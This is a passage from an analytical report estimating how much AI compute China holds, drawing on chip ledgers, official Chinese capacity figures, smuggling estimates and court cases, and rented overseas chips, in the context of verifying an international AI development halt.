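Another way to get a national figure is to list every known AI cluster and add up their compute. Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news reports, outside databases and social media posts, then studies them with satellite images and building permits. This works well where companies tell investors about their data centers and local governments publish permits, but badly where neither happens.

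The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and China had 15%. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data has limited coverage and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Undercounting China's chips doesn't necessarily mean undercounting its share, however. The list gave China 15%, while the customs dataset gives it about 10%. Two likely reasons are that they cover different years and that the list also missed a great deal of American compute. The list's percentages describe only the clusters that researchers found, so multiplying them by a world total is not a sound way to estimate a country's compute.

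Cluster lists also mix existing sites with planned ones. The Federal Reserve's chart of planned clusters runs to 2030 and counts undated projects in that year's total. It omits China for lack of information. Anyone who added up such a list would give countries full credit for huge projects they have only announced, and very little credit to a country that announces few.

This is the most likely explanation for a 2025 ranking that credited the United Arab Emirates with over 23 million H100e. The figure can't refer to chips in operation, because the whole world had bought only about 20 million H100e by the end of that year. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100 with cooling, 23 million H100s would draw about 32 gigawatts, roughly 17 times the capacity that OpenAI was renting at the time. Newer chips use less power for the same work, but even half that amount would be wildly implausible. A government that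 used this ranking to plan a halt would have worried far more about the United Arab Emirates than about China.

### Official totals

Official figures are available for China, but they are hard to interpret. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is aiming for 9,800 exaFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity by 2030. An exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. If the ministry means 8-bit operations, the target equals about 4.9 million H100e. If it means 16-bit operations, at which an H100 is half as fast, the target equals about 9.8 million. Assuming the wrong number format therefore makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two, apart from any uncertainty about whether the chips exist.

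The target also describes planned capacity. Even a count of what China has built would be hard to use without knowing whether it included old chips, empty racks or machines that nobody had rented. Officials who have promised a certain capacity have an incentive to count all of them.

### Finding sites that nobody declares

These methods work best for large sites that nobody is trying to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a pessimistic assessment of the chances of finding small or hidden sites, since 10,000 H100s need only about as much power as a factory.

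Chinese chips should be easier to spot than Nvidia's because they use more power for the same computing power. Horinger's figures work out at about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, or about 2.7 with cooling and other equipment, roughly twice the figure for an H100. A secret site with 10,000 H100e of Ascend chips would draw about 27 megawatts and have about 30% as much cooling equipment as the average AI building at Horinger. An analyst already looking at the site's roof would probably notice that equipment, but one searching a whole country might not, especially if the chips were in a factory that already had cooling towers.

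A site with 1,000 H100e would be far harder to find. It would draw between 1.4 and 2.7 megawatts, depending on the chips, or about as much as 1,400 to 2,700 American homes by Epoch AI's comparison of one gigawatt to a million homes. Satellite images alone would probably never reveal it.

Such a site would still be large enough to matter. At the efficiency MIRI assumes for H100s, 1,000 of them would reach its draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and 10,000 in a little over one day. Training a current frontier model takes more computation, which would leave more time to find the site. Running an existing dangerous model could take much less computation.

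A government might be able to hide compute inside a known data center. The uncertainty about Horinger spans more than 100,000 H100e, so adding another 10,000 on the same campus would not noticeably change the estimate. Smaller Chinese sites also offer many places to hide compute. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites, at Bayin Ulanqab and Wuhu, that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If Horinger has only about a tenth of Huawei's 910Cs, most of the rest are probably at smaller sites.

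Tracking chips from the day of sale, as *Mechanisms to Verify* recommends, would avoid this search. A coalition led by the United States could at least start with Nvidia's records and look for the point where they lose track of the chips. To track Huawei chips, it would need Huawei's sales records, which it would have to steal if China didn't cooperate.

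## How much AI compute is inside China

China had about 1.6 to 2 million H100e inside its borders at the end of 2025, and probably has 3 to 5 million now. Some estimates are higher, mostly because they include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, where someone outside China may be able to switch them off.

### Adding up the chips

In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published the most detailed public count, Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Zakaria tried to count every chip that Chinese companies had obtained by any route, and reached a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

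| Route | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers are the most certain part of the total. Before the export controls of October 2022, these customers could buy Nvidia's A100, and Zakaria estimates that they bought about 198,000. That figure is less certain because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide. Sales of its China-only models are easier to trace. Nvidia sold about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, followed by about 1.5 million H20s.

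H20s make up three quarters of the foreign chips that China bought legally, but less than half of those chips' total compute in H100 equivalents (H100e). Zakaria thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, the total for legal purchases would rise from 460,000 H100e to about 1.7 million.

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. The next largest supplier, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, had sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are weak and add only 70,500 H100e. Eight smaller designers, including Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon, add about 133,000 H100e. Some of these sales figures stop in mid-2025, so the Chinese-made total probably slightly undercounts the number of chips.

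Zakaria's estimate may be too high because it uses the rated speed of Huawei's 910C, which is about 77% of an H100's. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that the chip reached about 60% of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests. Using that result would lower Huawei's total by about 110,000 H100e. Zakaria also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

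The range for the total is wider than it should be. The four low ends add up to 1.75 million and the four high ends to 4.8 million, which is almost exactly the interval in the last row. The true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are mostly unrelated, a 90% interval for the total would be narrower.

More than a third of the total is compute rented abroad. The other 1.8 million H100e are in China, or just under 1.4 million excluding smuggled chips.

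### An estimate from workloads

A second ChinaTalk article, Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, started from what Chinese users and developers do with AI. It estimated that all inference in China, from chatbots to video recommendations, would keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Deployed inference chips are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so serving this load takes about 431,000 H100e.

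For training, he started with the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised them by half because he thought Chinese developers underreport. He then estimated how many training runs other Chinese developers carry out, including failed ones, and reached a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training cluster runs four months a year at 80% utilization, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so that total would require about 128,000 H100e.

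Finally, he assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, because the rest are in transit, newly installed, idle between runs or in reserve:

$$\frac{237{,}000/0.55 \;+\; 298{,}000{,}000/2{,}336}{0.20} \approx 2.8 \text{ million H100e}$$

Zakaria and Corvino didn't compare numbers until both had finished, and Zakaria takes the match as a sign that they may be on the right track. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last step divides by 20%, a figure that comes from conversations and other people's guesses. Using 30% would give 1.9 million, and using 10% would give 5.6 million. Corvino also says the two estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

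The last step also seems to count idle chips twice. The numerator already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, the numerator should include only those chips, about 280,000 by Corvino's numbers. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published estimate.

The two totals also may not describe the same thing. Corvino's covers chips that China has purchased, while more than a third of Zakaria's is rented. Their agreement helps rule out a Chinese stock of ten million H100e at that time, but it doesn't show whether the total was nearer to 1.5 million or 3 million.

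Official data on utilization don't resolve this either. China's industry ministry put nationwide utilization of computing facilities at 71.4% in mid-2026 (闫, 2026, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*). Using that rate in place of Corvino's 20% would give an estimate of about 780,000 H100e in China, fewer than its own chipmakers had sold it. The ministry may be measuring something else, such as the share of capacity that customers have rented, and its figure covers ordinary computing as well as AI.

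### Why published shares range from 5% to an eighth

There are at least four figures for China's share of the world's AI compute, and they differ mostly in what they count. The lowest comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, expresses the same ownership data in gigawatts.

| Share | What it covers | Source |
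|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips | Epoch AI, ownership data |
| About 10% | Chips located in China, including Chinese-made ones | Epoch AI, customs data |
| About 11% | Chips that Chinese companies own, measured by power | Europe 2031 |
| About an eighth | Chips located in China plus chips rented abroad | Zakaria |

Zakaria's ledger reproduces three of these shares if the world total is Epoch AI's 20 million H100e. Legal purchases and Huawei's chips total 1.16 million H100e, or just under 6%. Including chips from smaller Chinese designers raises the share to about 7%, and including smuggled chips raises it to 9%. Rented chips bring it to 14%, which is closer to a seventh than to the eighth that Zakaria gives.

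The 11% figure differs because it measures power instead of computing capacity. Europe 2031 notes that the same chips make up about 5% of the world's H100e but 11.5% of its power, since Chinese hardware uses more electricity for the same computation. The figure is close to the 10% from customs data only by coincidence, so neither confirms the other. A share of power is useful for planning electricity grids, and perhaps for finding data centers, but it overstates China's computing capacity.

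The 10% figure is the best starting point for assessing a halt because it counts chips by location. The 5% figure leaves out chips that would keep running if China refused to join, and the one-eighth figure includes chips in other countries.

### Beijing's own figure

The Chinese government says the country had 1,590,000 petaflops of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of 2025. A petaflop here is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

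The figure appears in two official Chinese documents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), a five-year plan for the telecommunications sector, lists it as 1,590 exaflops without giving a number format. The annual report of the National Data Administration, another government agency, does give one. According to 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, it puts the total at 1.59 million petaflops in FP16, meaning 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

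$$\frac{1.59\times10^{21}}{9.89\times10^{14}} \approx 1.6 \text{ million H100s}$$

This total falls between Zakaria's 1.4 million without smuggled chips and his 1.8 million with them, and is about a fifth below the two million implied by Epoch AI's smuggling study. Some gap is expected, since companies with smuggled chips have a reason not to report them, and chips in warehouses may not count as capacity. The total could also be too high if it includes old or broken machines. Still, this comparison is more reassuring than the one between the two ChinaTalk articles, because the official figure presumably comes from data center operators and doesn't depend on Nvidia's accounts or an assumed utilization rate.

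China's reported intelligent computing capacity grew almost eighteenfold in the year from the end of 2024, but much of the increase probably comes from a change in number format. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives 90 exaflops of intelligent computing at the end of 2024, as part of a national total of 280. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) states that total in 32-bit operations, which AI chips perform much more slowly than 16-bit ones.

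The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares China's official compute total with the country's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, and reports some experts' suggestion of a "dark pool" of compute. The ratio between the two figures is almost no evidence of hidden AI chips, because the Top500 ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic and includes only those whose owners submit results, so most AI data centers are missing from it.

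### Growth in 2026 and the target for 2030

The official total had risen to 2,592 exaflops by the end of September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). That equals about 2.6 million H100s. Xinhua reports that the total grew 146% in a year, which implies about 1,050 exaflops in September 2025. The total must therefore have grown by half in the last three months of 2025. No quarter since then has added as much. Operators may have rushed to finish sites by December, or officials may have started counting more sites.

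The increase since December, 63% in nine months, is a better guide to the current pace. It amounts to a little less than a doubling per year. If that growth has continued, the official figure is now close to three million H100s. The same growth would bring the estimate of two million H100e at the end of 2025 to somewhat more than 3.5 million. A tenth of the roughly 50 million H100e sold worldwide would be five million.

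The lower figures seem more likely. The 10% share is an average since 2022, and the American share of new compute has been rising. China's stock is also growing more slowly than the world's, which has increased about two and a half times this year. If China now has 3 to 3.5 million H100e, its share has fallen to 6% or 7%. Corvino's scenarios of 5, 11 and 22 million H100e for the end of 2026 all look too high.

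China is also building larger sites. The number of facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips rose from 42 at the end of 2025 to 52 in September. Huawei's campus at Horinger is due to get a building for 100,000 of its newer Ascend 950 chips, according to Epoch AI.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TechNode (2026). The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Even if each chip matched an H100, 160,000 of them would add only about 8% to the AI compute China had at the end of 2025.

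The ministry's plan sets a target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030. This is almost certainly in 16-bit operations too, because the table with the target starts from the same 1,590 exaflops. The target therefore equals just under ten million H100s, or about a fifth of what the world has already bought.

That goal is not ambitious by recent standards. China's compute would need to grow by about 37% a year to reach it, and at this year's pace it would get there in late 2028. The planned investment is also only slightly more than in the previous five years, when China invested 3.7 trillion yuan according to the plan's table. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) converts the new total to $566 billion. Much of the money goes to things like mobile networks.

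An official at a state research center, quoted by Xinhua, expects inference to make up 85% of intelligent computing by 2030. If that happens, a halt that covered only training would leave most of China's compute running.

### Who owns the chips, and how fast Beijing could stop them

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of China's AI compute by owner, and Epoch AI's ownership data put all Chinese buyers into one category. The main owners are large technology companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei; state-owned telecommunications carriers; and local governments, often through companies they control. China Mobile, the largest carrier, is building gigawatt-scale sites, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

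The chips are widely scattered. Zakaria's ledger contains about 4.4 million chips inside China, excluding smuggled ones. Even if the 42 largest facilities at the end of 2025 had held an average of 50,000 chips, they would have held less than half of the total. That average is generous, since Horinger is probably one of the largest and has only about 113,000.

Provincial figures also show that the chips are widely spread. Guizhou, one of the main data center provinces, had more than 150 exaflops in 2025 and 50 data centers built or under construction, according to China Daily (2026). The city of Beijing had 60 exaflops, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan*. If both figures use the same number format as the national total, Guizhou holds only about 8% of the country's compute and Beijing about 4%.

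This makes large training runs harder. Blablová and Rahman argued in 2025 that Huawei's output was spread too thinly across dozens of developers to train frontier models. Inference doesn't need chips to be so concentrated. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, says in its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025) that training a large base model takes a cluster of 10,000 advanced chips, while a center on the order of 100 petaflops is enough to run models or train small ones. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is only about 100 H100s. Beijing might therefore have to reach about 50 sites to stop frontier training, but many hundreds to stop a particular model from running anywhere.

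The Chinese government is in a fairly good position to find the country's computing facilities. The industry ministry announced in September that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide. A national platform monitors 1,129 facilities, according to CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. The government's control is much more limited, since it can assign jobs to only 110,000 petaflops, about 7% of the official total for 2025. Under the *算力互联互通行动计划*, an official plan to link computing facilities, this kind of coordination should cover the public computing resources of leading companies by the end of 2026 and most of the country's by 2028. The plan concerns capacity offered to customers, so it might not cover clusters that companies keep for their own use.

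Beijing could order a shutdown without the platform by instructing the carriers directly, summoning the heads of a few technology companies, and having grid operators cut power to sites that didn't comply. The largest sites might stop within a day or two. Centers under local governments would probably take longer, because the order would have to pass through provincial and city officials who may not know what each tenant is running. CAICT reports that use varies widely among AI data centers, especially those built by local governments or state-owned companies, so some of these may have little to stop. Private companies with smuggled chips would be the slowest to reach, since they have the most reason to stay off official lists.

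## How much smuggled chips add to China's compute

Smugglers probably brought in about a third of the AI compute that China had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled compute at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling was a secondary source of chips for China at the low end of that range, but at the high end it supplied more compute than legal imports and Chinese factories combined. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

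### How Epoch AI made its estimate

Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips at two points: where they leave the legal supply chain and where buyers in China purchase them. If the method works, the two estimates should roughly agree.

To estimate smuggling from the supply end, Epoch AI listed the diversions in 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had alleged, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

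Epoch AI estimated smuggling at the buying end by multiplying the number of Chinese sellers of banned chips by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal had reported more than 70 distributors in 2024, and Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 for that year and between 20 and 200 for 2025. Sales per seller are much less certain, at roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scaled up the total to cover the rest. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100 equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

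Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each distribution. It gave more weight to the supply-side estimate, where indictments include specific quantities. The combined median is still closer to the higher of the two medians, because both distributions have long upper tails that raise the average.

Averaging also narrows the range, because a very high draw from one distribution is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the errors at the two ends are unrelated, but the two ends share some evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, and some of the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times found on sale in mid-2025 may also have come from the largest diversion case. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

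### Why the range is so wide

Most of the uncertainty on the supply side comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that authorities or journalists have found. Epoch AI assumed a rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%.

Suppose investigators have found 300,000 smuggled H100e. The true total is 375,000 if they detect 80% of smuggling, 1.2 million if they detect 25%, and 3 million if they detect 10%. The last figure is more than the roughly two million H100e that China seems to have had in total, so a 10% detection rate is believable only if many of the 300,000 never reached China.

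Epoch AI's totals are lower than these because it discounts the reported cases. It counts between half and all of the servers in the largest case, Supermicro, and between none and all of the missing chips in the next largest, Megaspeed. It then treats about 80% of the reported volume as accurate. Taking the middle of each range reduces 282,000 H100e to about 150,000. Dividing that by a detection rate of 80% gives 190,000, and by a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million. These figures almost exactly match the interval Epoch AI published for the supply end, so the detection rate alone can account for nearly the whole range.

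There is little evidence for the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of other crimes, which found detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other kinds of smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments.

The number of investigators is a reason to expect a lower rate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. By comparison, BIS, the office that enforces US export controls, had an annual enforcement budget of about $55 million.

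The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about 90% of the alleged compute, so the detection rate depends largely on whether another operation of that size is still undiscovered. One could well surface, because most such investigations take years to develop, according to a defense lawyer quoted in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

### Two earlier estimates

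CNAS published the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China, covering only 2024. It modeled smuggling through shell companies that re-export small batches and cloud companies that buy large quantities and pass on some of the chips. In a ledger for ChinaTalk, Zakaria projected the CNAS figure through 2025. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, as Epoch AI reports them.

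| | CNAS | Zakaria | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100e through 2025 | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than Zakaria's in H100e but only 23% higher in number of chips. The rest of the difference comes from the mix of chip models. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which is much faster than the H100. This assumption seems reasonable, because the Financial Times reported that the B200, a Blackwell model, was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market, and the Supermicro indictment also mentions the B200.

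The three estimates agree fairly well, but two of them draw on the third, from CNAS. Zakaria built on CNAS's result, and Epoch AI largely used CNAS's method to model the buying side. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is the main new evidence.

As a simpler check, CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers could easily exaggerate their stock or list chips that other sellers were also offering.

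### Servers missing from Malaysia's records

Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on catching smugglers. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments in 2024 and 2025. At the price of the Supermicro servers, about $18,000 per H100e, that gap would represent about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median.

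Smuggling would explain why the servers appear in China's records but not in Malaysia's. Selling banned chips is legal in China, so an importer there can declare them. The exporter has more reason to hide them, especially since 2025, when Malaysia began requiring permits to ship advanced American AI chips.

The gap between Malaysia's $0.6 billion of recorded exports and China's $3.8 billion of recorded imports could also have innocent explanations. Customs offices often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by the shipment's next destination. If a Malaysian factory sold servers through Singapore, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Singapore. The two countries might also classify the same machine under different trade codes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January,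 but these two effects are too small to explain the gap.

Even a real gap in the records wouldn't prove that the servers held banned chips. Some may have had no AI chips, and others may have had H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a license until April 2025. The trade gap makes large-scale smuggling through Malaysia more believable, but adding it to the alleged cases could count some servers twice.

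### The main cases

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. They accuse him of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. The indictment alleges that most of the front company's servers went to China, including $510 million worth in the spring of 2025.

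Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Supermicro received a grand jury subpoena, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Supermicro itself was not a defendant in the case, and Gerut reported in May that an internal investigation was under way.

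Taiwan indicted nine people in August over forged documents that allegedly covered up illegal server exports to China. They include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

The Megaspeed case is less settled. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia didn't visit, so Epoch AI allows that none may have gone to China.

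The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Singapore investigated possible false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, the company's former chief executive, had committed a crime. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to the Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

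Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026), Nvidia says it has no reason to believe that anyone compromised its secrets or US national security. It also says it complies with export rules and can't see where hardware goes after it leaves authorized channels. In November 2026, amid scrutiny of Megaspeed and reports of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, Nvidia announced that he was stepping down as chief executive. Treasury Secretary Bessent questioned whether Nvidia had a culture of complying with export controls and called for a successor from outside the company.

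Smaller cases add little to the total but show that the trade has continued. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 banned Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These findings come from public records, and no court has tested them. If the shipments were priced like the Supermicro servers, they amounted to about 750 H100e, or roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Kondi thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher.

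On 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another, which officials declined to name, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Customs officials believe the same syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts, including a shipment of 72 servers they seized in June. They have questioned a Malaysian firm, and the investigation was still open in late October.

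Company checks also stop some orders. In another American case, prosecutors allege that three people used a false buyer in Thailand to try to buy 750 servers for $170 million, most of them with banned chips. Gerut reports that one company's compliance controls stopped the deal.

### What smuggling changes for a halt

A coalition that used sales records to plan a halt would look for smuggled chips in the wrong country. The Taiwanese company Gigabyte said on 30 November that it had shipped a server to Malaysia that later turned up in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*. Going by Gigabyte's sales records, the coalition would count those chips as being in Malaysia, where the government could have their power cut. Each such mistake would lead the coalition to overestimate the compute within its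 reach and underestimate China's.

Smuggled chips also lose the maker's support. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service for diverted systems, and that diversion is a "recipe for failure" as systems become larger and more complex. That may well be true of a cluster that has to run for years, but the lack of support also gives the coalition less leverage in an emergency, because it can't threaten to withdraw support that the owners already do without.

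A coalition order has no legal force over smuggled chips once they are in China. The Chinese government might find many of them more easily than the US government could, because importers declare some at customs and public universities buy others through recorded contracts. The chips' owners also have more reason to hide them from American investigators than from Chinese officials. If China joined a halt, smuggled chips would therefore be a smaller problem than their absence from Western records suggests.

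Some smuggled chips may not stay in China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell banned Nvidia chips to Russia. These are sales offers, so they don't show how many chips reached Russia.

### Smuggled chips against legal and Chinese-made ones

Legal imports and Chinese-made chips come to about 1.36 million H100e in Zakaria's ledger. Adding different smuggling estimates to that total gives the following shares of world compute. The world total stays at 20 million H100e because Nvidia's sales already include the chips that smugglers later moved.

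| Smuggled H100e | Share of compute in China | China's share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (Epoch AI, low) | 18% | 8% |
| 452,000 (Zakaria) | 25% | 9% |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI, median) | 33% | 10% |
| 1.6 million (Epoch AI, high) | 54% | 15% |

By the median estimate, smugglers brought in more compute than Nvidia sold to China legally, but less than Chinese companies made. Under the high estimate, China would have almost three million H100e, nearly twice the official count of about 1.6 million H100s. That is possible only if the official count missed most of the smuggled chips or Zakaria's other figures are too high, so the true figure is more likely in the lower part of Epoch AI's range.

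Smuggled chips probably matter more for training than their share of China's compute suggests. CNAS reports that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware is known, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Smugglers also supplied faster chips than Nvidia could legally sell in China at the time. But many of the reported orders were for a few hundred chips, and a developer would have to combine many of them to train a frontier model.

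Smuggled chips make up a smaller share of China's compute for running models. If each H20 were counted as a full H100, Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute would be about a fifth of China's total.

No comparable estimate exists for 2026. Smuggling roughly tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, but the exposure of several large operations may have slowed it since. In November BIS also began requiring licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and Malaysia says it is working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, the smuggled total would be 660,000 H100e. If it continued at the 2025 rate, the total is now about 1.1 million. These totals are equal to between about a fifth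 and somewhat more than a third of China's stock of 3 to 3.5 million H100e.

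## Chinese firms renting AI compute abroad

A Chinese company that can't legally import Nvidia's best chips can rent them in another country instead of buying smuggled ones. Zakaria estimates that Chinese firms rent the equivalent of about a million H100s this way, more than smugglers have brought into China. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licenses for the larger rentals. Whether that makes a halt easier depends on where these firms get their compute next.

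### Who rents from whom

The simplest arrangement is to rent from an American cloud company. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of American export rules, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle and Google. ByteDance and Oracle also have a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

American companies can also rent out chips inside the United States. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) says Chinese firms probably use these chips, though there is little information about it. The firms seem to prefer chips in other countries, where the US government can't collect intelligence as easily.

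Chinese firms also rent from foreign cloud companies, including neoclouds, which are small companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Tan gives the size of two deals. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips (about 37,500 H100e). INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 Blackwell chips (somewhat under 6,000 H100e) in an Indonesian data center to train financial and scientific models. ByteDance has also worked with the provider Aolani Cloud, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zakaria cites. In November 2026 Moonshot, a leading Chinese model developer, was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

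In some arrangements, more companies stand between the chips and their user. The New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An official who asked only who owned the building or operated the chips would not learn that Alibaba was involved. Tan reports that Chinese customers have also reserved much of the compute that American cloud companies and others are building in Southeast Asia, on contracts of five to seven years.

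Older American rules gave Chinese firms a reason to rent chips instead of buying them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even one outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the requirement still applied, though it let genuine data center operators keep using the chips they had. A Chinese subsidiary in Singapore therefore couldn't easily buy Nvidia chips, but it could rent them from a Malaysian or American owner.

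### Why the estimates differ so much

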